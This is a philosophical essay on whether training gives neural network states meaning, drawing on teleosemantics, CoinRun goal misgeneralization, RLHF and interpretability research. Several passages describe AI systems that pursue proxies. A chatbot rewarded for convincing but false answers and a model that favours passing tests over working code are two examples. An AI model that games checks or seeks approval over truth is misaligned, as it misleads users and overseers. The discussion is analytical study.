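The models give different results partly because the modellers chose different worlds. Barrett's states have no natural groups, so his Wookiees can't discover any. Prakash and colleagues consider all possible payoffs, most of which have nothing to do with similarity. Martínez gives his beetle two kinds of tree that call for opposite choices. Each model shows what would happen in the kind of world it describes, but not how common such worlds are.

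What counts as "likeness" also depends on the modeller. In the plant example, plant 3 belongs with plants 1 and 2 because the scores measure leaf shape. If they had measured the amount of poison, plant 3 might have been far from all the others, and then sorting by likeness would have given the same result as sorting by payoff. O'Connor sets aside the general question of whether one thing is objectively more like a second than a third, and says her conclusions apply best to simple cases, such as the lengths of bridges. But the dispute about natural kinds is largely about harder cases, where things are alike in some ways and not in others.

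The models also start with a fixed list of states that the creatures meet repeatedly, whereas real animals meet new things. If a sixth plant appeared with a leaf score of 8.5, the animal would have no record of its payoff and would have to guess from the most similar plants. Guessing well in such cases is the main benefit that Millikan claims for concepts of real kinds, and games with a fixed list leave it out. Adding new plants to a model wouldn't be enough to test her claim, because the modeller would still have to decide whether similar leaves went with similar payoffs.

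To find out which model fits a real cow, researchers would have to measure how the plants in its pasture differ, and separately measure what each plant does for the cow in every way the cow uses it. They could then see how the cow sorts plants for which the two sets of measurements conflict.

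## Whether training gives a network's internal states a meaning

Nobody has a record of every plant that fed the cow's ancestors, so any claim about why selection kept one of the cow's skills involves some guesswork. Engineers can record every example and reward that an artificial neural network receives in training. They can also test the trained network in situations where only one of two things that always occurred together in training is present. Networks are therefore good test cases for teleosemantics, provided that training can give an internal state a function.

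### Training compared with selection

A neural network is a set of simple units connected in layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Engineers usually start with random weights. For each training example, the network produces an output, and a formula converts the output into a single number, the loss, which is higher when the output is worse. A program then works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and adjusts the weights to lower it:

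new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit increase in that weight)

If the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in a weight, and the step size is 0.001, the weight goes down by 0.002. The program repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, it adjusts the weights so that actions that led to a reward become more likely.

Training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters most for functions, which is that a thing's effect can explain why it is there. Hearts exist because they pump blood, and a pattern of weights may be in the finished network because it lowered the loss. Both processes also leave by-products that have no function. The thumping of the heart is one example, and some patterns left over from the network's random starting weights may be another.

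Training differs from natural selection, which works on a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of descendants. Training normally changes a single network, and the program calculates which change will help without trying out rival versions. This makes training more like learning than evolution, but Millikan and Shea both accept learning as a source of functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, add that AI systems arguably go through selection too, at least as much as other artefacts do, because their designers choose between possible designs.

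In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that, for a state to have meaning, its carrying information must have helped the system persist or reproduce. Training meets this requirement only loosely. Nothing in training corresponds to starving or being eaten, because when a network does badly, the program changes its weights. What persists is a pattern of weights, and the network continues to exist whether or not that pattern lasts.

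People also choose what counts as success, but that alone doesn't rule out functions. Shepherds chose which dogs to breed, and herding is still the function of those dogs' instincts. In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model then differs from a simple controller, such as one that holds an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune both to guide behaviour successfully, and people judge the success of both. One could answer that the controller has a very simple representation of temperature, or deny that it has one by using Shea's requirement that a system produce its outcome in varied conditions. Neither answer depends on whether people chose the goal. Their choice does cause a different problem, because what people want from a network may not be what its training rewards.

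### What a credit score is about

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a neural network called SmartCredit. Lucie applies for a mortgage, SmartCredit outputs the number 550, and the bank turns her down because her credit score is too low. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The network's design can't be the answer, since engineers could have trained a network with the same design to guess people's favourite films. They trained this one on millions of old cases, using a loss that increased with the distance between its output and a human assessor's score.

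Cappelen and Dever propose taking philosophers' theories of human language and removing whatever applies only to humans. They adapt Kripke's theory to explain how an output can mean "high risk" because of its causal history. They use a teleosemantic idea to explain predication, or what makes the output apply that description to Lucie.

The training history also supports a less welcome reading, that Lucie's score represents what an assessor would have given her rather than her creditworthiness. SmartCredit's loss depended on assessors' decisions, not on whether borrowers repaid their loans. Suppose the assessors had been prejudiced against people who like French films, and SmartCredit lowers Lucie's score for that reason. The score would then be wrong as a representation of her creditworthiness, but it might be exactly right as a representation of the score an assessor would have given her.

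The definition of meaning in Abram Demski's blog post *Teleosemantics!* supports the second reading. For Demski, a symbol means "what the symbolic construct has been optimized to accurately reflect", and training optimised SmartCredit's output to reflect the assessors' scores. The definition is harder to apply to states deep inside the network, because the loss measures only the final output. One would have to show that a state lowered the loss by accurately reflecting something.

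*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, another blog post, describes a version of teleosemantics on which Swampman's thoughts would have meaning, because we would still understand them best as optimised to match the world. On that version, a network whose weights matched a trained network's by chance could have states with the same content. A record of the training would then be evidence about content but would not determine it.

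### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the game and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

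Suppose the researchers had instead rewarded the network for reaching the end of the level. The table compares the two rules.

| What happens | Reward for the coin | Reward for the end of the level |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the character reaches the end, where the coin is | 10 | 10 |
| Test: the character misses the coin and reaches the end | 0 | 10 |
| Test: the character gets a coin in the middle and stops | 10 | 0 |

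Only the case in the first row occurred in training. With the same starting weights and the same random choices, both rules would have led to the same adjustments and the same finished network. So the rewards alone can't show that the network learned to get coins rather than to reach the end.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the trained network generally ignored it and took the character to the end of the level. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their network got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest the network's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and other hazards. In one level, the character kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

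Suppose that some internal state makes the character keep moving right. The four rules for content give it the following contents.

| Rule | What the state represents | Is it wrong when the coin is elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Neander | Something visible, such as a way through to the right | No |
| Millikan | A coin to the right | Yes |
| Papineau | A coin to the right, if the purpose is to get coins | Yes |
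| Shea | Probably a coin to the right | Yes |

Millikan's rule gives this result because moving right brought a reward in training only when the coin was there. The position of the end wall also matched every time, but touching the wall without the coin would have brought none. Shea's rule probably gives the same result, since the end of the level explains the network's success only because the coin was there.

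It is odd to say that a state represents a coin if coins have no effect on it. Papineau accepted a similar result about the kimu, whose response to red keeps them away from predators they may never have seen, and he could accept this one. But content assigned in this way explains why training kept the state and tells us little about what the network will do next. Anyone who expected a state about coins to guide the character to coins would have been wrong in the test. The content Neander would assign predicts the network's behavior better, but doesn't explain why the network did well in training.

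One part of the network, the actor, chooses moves. Another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. The training program uses these estimates to adjust the actor. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic on 950 images and found that its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but the actor moved the character through the wall and onwards all 114 times the character reached it. So the two parts seem to have been tuned to different things, the critic to the wall and the actor to moving right, although the reward was for neither.

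### What more varied training changes

The coin and the end of the level were indistinguishable only because the training levels were so uniform. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the network became much better at getting coins wherever they were. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, and the resulting network went to coins in any part of a level. These results fit theories based on function, because changing what earned the reward also changed what the network did.

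A second game fits them less well. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and it later moved the mouse to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained networks with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner. Going to the corner no longer always worked, but the networks still relied on location until the region was quite large. The history of rewards already fit "cheese" better than "corner", but training had not yet produced an internal state that matched it.

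Sometimes neither the reward nor the location favours one answer over another. In another maze, the researchers rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had rewarded colour and shape equally, so the preference for colour must have come from the way the network and its training program work. This preference for yellow things gives no support to defenders of natural kinds who might hope that a network will prefer real groupings where its rewards leave a choice open, as Quine thought people's innate sense of similarity does.

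Armstrong and colleagues dealt with the missing coins using their own method, which they were promoting. The method let the network explore 50 new levels without any reward, then produced two candidates for what the reward had been for, roughly "reach the right" and "get the coin". A person looked at a picture typical of each and chose the coin. This choice supplied only one bit of information, but making it required knowing what the game was for. After more training based on the choice, the network got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

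### What a text predictor's states could be about

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. After "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every possible next token, perhaps a high one to "mat" and a low one to "aardvark". The loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text.

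In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models represent the world because their internal states meet five conditions drawn from different theories of representation. The states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have stable dispositions to act, so they don't claim to have shown that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires.

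Meeting every theory's condition is good evidence that a model represents something, but it doesn't show what the model represents. The theories can all imply that a representation is present and still assign it different contents, as they do in the toad's case. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question of content open, and acknowledge that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth.

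If predicting text is a model's only measure of success, its states may be about nothing but words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next token the model's proximate function, and whether the model fulfils it depends only on the text. Writers often claim that red makes bulls angry, though the movement of the cape is what provokes them. A model that predicts this false claim has still done what training rewards. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never encountered a coconut, so the word "coconut" in its messages seems to mean something only to the castaways.

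The argument that a network's internal states are about the world starts from the fact that people who live in the world wrote the text. A state that tracks how much rain has fallen in a story can help a model predict what the text will say about rivers, umbrellas and wet shoes. The concept WATER would have even more uses, since people write about drinking water, boiling it and drowning in it. Few tasks are as open-ended as predicting everything people write, and the argument from induction was strongest for concepts that a thinker uses to collect an open-ended range of facts.

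Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively think that prediction alone can be enough to give a network's internal states a meaning in some limited domains. Their example is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game and develops states that track the board. But the list of moves completely determines the position on the board, so such a model needs no facts beyond its text. By contrast, no amount of text determines whether the grass in a particular field is wet this morning. Models also learn to predict novels, lies and honest mistakes. If a state helps a model follow a story about a flood that never happened, the real world can't directly explain the state's success.

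Different models come to organise their data in similar ways, as if all of them were approaching one underlying reality, and some researchers take this as further evidence that the models' states represent the world. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity between models can't determine what either model represents. The disjunction problem would arise for a second model with the same pattern of activity just as it does for the first. They recommend finding out what a state does in a particular task and which later parts of the network use it. They also doubt whether it makes sense to assign content without specifying a task. This is a problem for anyone who asks what a text predictor's states are about in general, because the same state may play different roles in predicting a chemistry textbook and predicting a fairy tale.

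### Training for approval and for results

After training a chatbot to predict text, companies train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the chatbot's answers to the same question by standards such as helpfulness and honesty. Engineers train a second model to predict these rankings, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this connects the chatbot's internal states to the world. If raters reward true answers, training keeps states that help to produce them. Producing true answers becomes a function of the model, so a false answer is a failure by the model's own standard. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model could have this function even if it often failed.

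But raters reward answers they believe. If a rater thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a chatbot that says so gets as much reward as it would for a true answer to another question, and "Canberra" may get less. Truth and approval differ whenever a rater is mistaken, and the reward then follows approval, as in the case of the assessors' scores. In CoinRun, by contrast, the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

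Papineau's treatment of alarm calls doesn't help here. The vervets benefited only from calls about real eagles, but a chatbot gets the full reward for a false answer that convinces a rater. Reading its internal state as "the raters will approve of this" therefore explains more of its rewards than reading it as "this is true". A defender could reply that raters look things up, so most approval depends on truth, and many states will have lowered the loss by tracking facts. That reply seems right for facts that are easy to check and weakest for those that raters can't check.

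Others question what the argument would achieve even if it worked. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models might be just as successful without any such connection to the world, and what the connection is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say their argument doesn't show that models understand anything. It would provide a standard for error that doesn't depend on how users interpret the output. That standard is worth having unless approval explains the same facts better. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that what matters is a direct connection between representations and things, but holds that the problem is still unsolved.

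The case that a network's internal states are about the world is stronger when training rewards completed tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that are trained on images, language, and the robot's own posture and movements together. A robot that reaches for a cup in the wrong place will fail to pick it up, whatever anyone has written or believes about the cup. Training can therefore keep an internal state because that state tracks where the cup is. Merely attaching a language model to a robot's body wouldn't have this effect, since nothing would adjust the model's states when the robot failed.

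Even so, a reward for a task depends on some check that the task is done, and passing the check can differ from doing the task. Engineers might reward a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. If every program that passes also works, "works" and "passes the tests" earn the same reward, as "coin" and "end of the level" did. If some faulty programs pass, training favours "passes the tests". For systems that combine a language model with memory, search and other tools, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content belongs to the model, to one component or to the whole system, and suggest that different components may get their content in different ways.

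They also raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept, because prediction and reward favour different groupings than human life does. The fitness-tracking account would predict something close to this. For a text predictor, a useful state close to the concept GRASS might cover anything people write about the way they write about lawns, including artificial turf.

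### Reference borrowed from a language community

On the kinds view, a model's words can refer to water or grass whatever its engineers trained it for. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that most people have never encountered enriched uranium, yet can think and talk about it because they learned of it from others. A language model might come to refer to things in the same way. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, reports two arguments of this type. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's inputs are more than strings of letters, because they belong to a history in which people used those words to refer to things. Steffen Koch argued in 2025 that a model can inherit the reference of names and some other terms through the sort of chain from speaker to speaker that Kripke described.

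If a model's words refer to whatever the people who wrote its training text were referring to, then a chatbot's answer to a farmer who asks whether young sorghum is safe for cattle is about sorghum, and its truth depends on the plant. This holds whether training rewarded prediction, approval or results. Engineers on Twin Earth, where the liquid called "water" is XYZ instead of H2O, could train a model on the same text and end up with the same weights, but its word "water" would refer to XYZ, because the people who wrote the text had been drinking XYZ.

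This view makes it easy to say when a model's output is wrong. A chatbot that writes "clover is a grass" has written something false, even if the sentence was common in its training text and every rater liked it. But a model's words can't be more precise than the community's. If farmers and botanists use "grass" for different groups of plants, or if people's use of "water" is as divided as the experiments suggest, the model's words will be indefinite in the same ways.

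Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. It is doubtful that a language model intends anything. Cappelen and Dever would treat the need for an intention as one of the human details that a theory for AI should replace with something more general. Training might supply the replacement, since it adjusts a model until the model uses words much as people do. But then borrowing a word's reference from other speakers would depend on training, and the kinds view would need some of the same claims about function as its rival.

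The more serious limitation is that borrowing explains how a model's words refer, but not whether the model has concepts. A printed encyclopedia also contains words that refer to water, yet nobody concludes that it has a concept of water. Rhee accepts that words can inherit their reference, but argues that this doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Something inside the model has to select the right facts in each context. Rhee calls the descriptions, inferences and uses that do this a referential profile, and suggests that training stores such profiles in a model's weights. This is a reasonable account of how a model uses a word well. It explains less about what the word refers to, because a profile can be badly wrong about its subject, as a person's beliefs about arthritis can.

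The CoinRun network doesn't use words, so its states can't get their meaning from other speakers. If any of its states is about coins, its training has to explain why, just as selection and learning have to explain what the cow's GRASS is about. A language model could have both kinds of content, one taken from human speakers and one fixed by its training, and the two need not match. It might write a true sentence about grass using an internal state that covers both lawns and artificial turf, because people describe playing football on both in much the same words.

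## What experiments on neural networks show about what their features stand for

Researchers can investigate whether a language model has an internal state that covers both lawns and artificial turf, because they can read every number in the network and change any of them. They call such a state a feature, which is a unit (a single number in the network's activity) or a direction (a fixed mixture of many units) that they treat as standing for something. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that anyone who explains a network by its features is already treating them as representations, parts whose function is to carry information about something outside the network. Labeling a feature "grass" or "fear" is therefore a claim about what it represents.

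### Naming a feature from its inputs and its outputs

Researchers usually begin by running a lot of text through the network and collecting the passages that make a feature most active. They then label the feature with what these passages have in common, often using another language model. To check the label, they turn the feature up or down, called steering, and see how the output changes. If turning a feature up makes the network write about lawns, that supports the label "grass".

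The first step examines what makes the network produce the state, and steering tests what the rest of the network does with it. These correspond to the roles of producer and consumer in teleosemantics. But the teleosemantic rules for assigning content also depend on history. For example, steering might show that a state makes the word "war" more likely. On Millikan's rule, the state's content is the condition that had to hold in training for that effect to lower the loss, probably that the text was about to mention war.

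In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or changing it also changes the concept's effect on the network's predictions. Early work on image classifiers did poorly by this standard. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues compared the area of a picture where a unit was active with the area people had marked as, say, an airplane. They counted a match if the overlap was at least 4% of the two areas combined, and even their best examples reached only about 30%. One network had up to 37 units that matched "airplane". When the group later removed units, accuracy on the related class fell by only about 8% on average.

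Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the two ways of labelling directly. They took thousands of features from four language models. Some labels came from the passages that activated a feature most, and others from the words that the feature made more likely. Each label then faced two tests:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature if the label was right, and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average.
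- For the output test, the researchers turned up the feature, and separately two random ones, while the network wrote. Another language model had to say which of the three sets of text fitted the label, so a guess would be right a third of the time.

Labels based on inputs generally did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two usually gave the best results on both tests.

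One feature was active mainly in sentences about business competition, but when the researchers turned it up, the model wrote about war. Someone who knew only the inputs would have labelled it "business competition". The inputs and outputs together suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input and output labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23 the output label was more general, for another 23 the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13 they had no clear relation. So Neander and Millikan can disagree about a language model's features much as they disagree about the toad's.

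Labels based on inputs also depend on which texts the researchers used. Some features seem "dead" because nothing in those texts activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used labels based on outputs to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the model's main stream of activity but only 9% of those in another part of the network.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

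Single units are often hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that tries to rebuild the first network's activity from a few labelled parts. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run text through the language model and record its activity at one place. For GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, this gives a list of 768 numbers for each token.
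2. An encoder turns the list into a set of strengths, one for each of the autoencoder's latents. The strengths can't be negative, and most of them should be zero.
3. Each latent has its own direction. A decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's strength and adds up the results to rebuild the original list.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower a loss:

loss = squared error in the rebuilt list + λ × penalty for active latents

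The number λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up to use fewer latents. The latents' directions together make up its dictionary, and researchers choose how many latents it has. They then label each latent as they would any other feature.

The loss does not reward the autoencoder for finding the parts that the language model uses. Suppose a model represents colour and shape along two perpendicular directions, and a blue square has strength 1 on both BLUE and SQUARE. A small dictionary with a separate latent for each rebuilds this perfectly, and if the penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, it comes to 2λ. A larger dictionary can add a latent for blue squares, with a direction halfway between the other two. This latent needs a strength of only √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ with no loss of accuracy. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower loss, even though the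 model still represents colour and shape separately.

A related problem is that a single latent can split into several as the dictionary grows. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. There may then be no latent for punctuation in general, even if the language model's behaviour depends on that category.

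In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the latents of any autoencoder form a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They studied eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for a larger model. First, they added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. Some latents made the smaller one more accurate because they captured information it had missed. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing like it. Other latents made the smaller autoencoder less accurate because they repeated information it already contained in a different form.

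Next, they trained an autoencoder on the directions of another autoencoder's 49,152 latents, to see whether these could be built from simpler parts. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for rugby included parts for sports, Ireland and words beginning with R. The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so these breakdowns are incomplete. The initial letters have nothing to do with physics or rugby, but they help the language model predict text, which is what it learned to do.

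Even two autoencoders of the same size can learn different features from the same model and data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random numbers the autoencoders started from. With dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features.

### Varying concepts or a poor tool

Features that split and merge seem to be good evidence for the population view that concepts are collections of varying skills with no fixed boundaries. If researchers find one feature for grass with one dictionary and six with another, the model may not have a single concept GRASS that a label could refer to.

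However, the network stays the same in these experiments. Paulo and Belrose changed the autoencoder's starting point, and Leask and colleagues changed its size. The resulting features can differ because the autoencoders differ, so the differences don't show whether the concepts themselves vary. To find that out, researchers would have to train many networks and compare them.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes that sparse dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, such as punctuation with commas under it, even when the network represents them. Splitting is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent hierarchies.

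*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested the autoencoder method on a small network whose tasks put a known limit on how many meaningful features it could have. The number of features found stopped rising as the dictionary grew only when the penalty for active latents was high enough. Nobody knows in advance how many meaningful features a large language model has, so it is harder to tell which settings are right there.

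The strongest evidence that the tool is the cause comes from VPD, a method that divides up a network's weights instead of using a dictionary of its activity. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes how its developers gave VPD more and more components and counted how many became active at least once in a million tokens. The number stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With two dictionary methods related to sparse autoencoders, it rose roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

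This makes it unlikely that looking more closely at a network must always reveal more parts. It doesn't show that VPD's components are the right ones, since a method can produce the same wrong result every time. The components also needn't correspond to kinds in the world. A component might do one job in the network and still respond to a mixture of lawns, football pitches and words beginning with G.

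*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that the language model itself can merge features that usually occur together. A dictionary that merges them too will describe the model correctly, even though it won't match a list of what is in the world. To tell whether the merging comes from the model or from a fault in the dictionary, researchers need evidence about the model beyond how accurately the dictionary rebuilds its activity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that if two features always occur together in the recorded activity, no method that only tries to rebuild the activity can separate them without further assumptions. Fodor raised the same problem about the flies in the pond.

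Leask and colleagues recommend choosing whatever dictionary size suits the task. This differs from the fitness-tracking account, though the two may sound alike, because the dictionary is chosen for its usefulness to the researcher. A dictionary that is convenient for studying a model could be a bad guide to what is useful to the model itself.

### Cows on the beach

A label can also fail because the network has learned to rely on something other than what the label names. In 2018, Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona showed that a commercial image-recognition service could identify cows in mountain pastures but missed or misnamed cows on a beach, apparently because it relied on the surroundings. The researchers mainly studied photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and found that networks were much worse at recognising animals in places where no training pictures had been taken.

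Someone who labelled a feature of such a network by looking at the photographs that activate it most would see cows in all of them and write "cow". The beach pictures show that this label predicts the network's behaviour badly, but they don't determine what the feature represents. It might represent cows and miss the ones on beaches, or it might represent cows in pastures and be correct not to respond to cows on beaches. The same question remains open for the network that played CoinRun.

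By 2019, researchers knew that changes invisible to people could make a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. That year, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues changed pictures in this way and labelled each one with the network's mistaken answer. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. The group then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The new network classified about 63% of them correctly in a task with ten classes, where guessing would have given 10%. The invisible patterns must therefore carry information about what is in ordinary pictures.

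Freiesleben concludes that networks learn both human concepts and others that people don't use, and speculates that there may be many more useful concepts of the second sort. For example, a texture typical of sweaters predicts sweaters well, though people identify them by shape and sleeves. This fits the view that success decides which categories a system forms, but it's also compatible with the kinds view, because a creature can track a kind by an unfamiliar sign. The difficulty comes when the sign appears without the kind. A panda with a gibbon's texture added is still a panda, and a network that had learned which cues matter most would classify the animal by its shape rather than its texture.

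Both studies are now old, and some later networks rely less on these cues. One test uses pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People choose the shape about 96% of the time, while most earlier networks did so 20% to 30% of the time. In 2023, researchers at Google reported 87% for a much larger network, ViT-22B. Backgrounds remained a problem for at least some later systems. Qizhou Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that versions of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, recognised polar bears less reliably on grass than on snow, although larger versions did better. CLIP dates from 2021, so this result may not apply to the newest systems.

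Freiesleben also reports evidence that networks learn more than shortcuts. Engineers routinely take a network trained on one set of pictures, adjust it slightly and use it for a different task, with good results even when they have little new data. This would not work if the network's features reflected only quirks of the first set, so it shows that they capture something more general, though not that they match human categories.

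### Whether different systems converge

If very different systems formed the same categories, that would suggest that the world determined those categories rather than any one system's needs. John Wentworth, an independent AI researcher, expects a wide range of minds to use roughly the same high-level concepts, because these summarise the information about one part of the world that is useful for predicting other parts. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis.

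Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to make this precise with what they call natural latents. Suppose the plants in a field of ryegrass are divided into two batches. A summary of what the plants share, such as the genes typical of ryegrass, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. First, once you know the summary, learning more about one batch tells you nothing further about the other. Second, you could work out the summary from either batch alone. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two thinkers make the same predictions about the plants and each has such a summary, either summary can be translated into the other, at least approximately.

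This result gives a mathematical form to Millikan's idea that members of a real kind are alike for a reason. FORAGE is a worse candidate because the things it covers have much less in common. But the result assumes that each thinker already has such a summary and that their predictions agree. It doesn't show that a cow or a trained network will form one.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a related proposal made by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, is that neural networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. They found that as networks become larger and more capable, their internal activity becomes more similar, even when one handles pictures and another text. Landau and Keren note that the hypothesis can be read modestly, as a claim about a shared statistical structure behind the data. But Huh's group also linked it to convergent realism, the view that successful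 scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world.

To compare a picture network with a text network, researchers can record the activity that photographs produce in one and their captions produce in the other. A local measure counts how many of, say, the ten photographs nearest to a given one have captions among the ten nearest to its caption. A global measure compares the whole pattern of similarities in the two networks.

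Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can inflate such scores. The score that two unrelated networks would get by chance on a common global measure grows roughly in proportion to the number of units in a layer, if the number of examples stays the same. For the local measure, the chance score is:

expected overlap = k ÷ (n − 1)

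Here k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of examples. With ten neighbours and 1,000 examples, it is about 1%, however large the networks are. Depth causes another problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a close match by chance.

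Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling the examples, so that photographs no longer went with their own captions, and redoing the comparison each time. They counted a similarity only if it exceeded what shuffled examples would usually produce. After this correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. The networks' representations still matched substantially in which examples were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

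*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the dispute to different standards of agreement. Huh's group claimed convergence by the most demanding standard, but their evidence came from shared neighbours, one of the weakest standards. Others accept that networks align but reject the explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh's group seem to treat the probabilities of events in the world as what the networks' representations converge on. Those probabilities are not themselves a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge on them.

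If two networks place the same things close together, that is modest evidence for natural kinds. When both put ryegrass close to fescue and far from lorries, each has learned something about which things are alike. But this agreement doesn't show where one category ends. A chain of close neighbours might lead from ryegrass through sedge to rushes without any gap.

The networks also learned from similar material, because people wrote the text, took the photographs and chose the captions, usually for ordinary human purposes. Franklin-Hall's proposal requires agreement between inquirers whose aims and abilities really differ. A better test would compare a language model with, for example, a network trained only on chemical measurements of plants to predict which plants insects will eat. If both grouped grasses together, human habits of description would be a less likely explanation for the agreement.

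### A direction for truth

Researchers have claimed to find a direction in language models that separates true statements from false ones. They collect simple true and false statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru", and record the model's activity at the last token, when it has processed the whole statement. Then they subtract the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Either method gives a direction along which true statements usually score higher.

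A feature that separates true statements from false ones could be labelled "truth", "widely believed" or "likely to appear in text", because true statements are also more likely to be widely believed and to appear in text. To choose between these labels, researchers need statements that fit some of them but not others.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Likely text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
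| Paris is not in Peru | Yes | Yes | No |
| The frog turned into a prince | No | No | Yes |
| Red makes bulls angry | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row separates truth from common belief, and most sets of test statements contain few like it. These sets tend to cover facts that careful people agree on, such as the locations of cities.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2023 that early probes that worked well on ordinary statements could fail on negated ones, like the one in the second row. To test whether probes merely detect likely text, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely text. It did badly on negated statements, and probes trained on suitable sets of true and false statements did better. This is good evidence that the direction is more than a measure of how probable a sentence is.

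*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses two measures of whether a truth direction carries over from one task to another. The first is the angle between directions found with different tasks, which should be close to zero if the model has a single truth direction. The second is how often a probe trained on one task gives a random true statement from another task a higher score than a random false one. A probe that scored statements at random would do so half the time.

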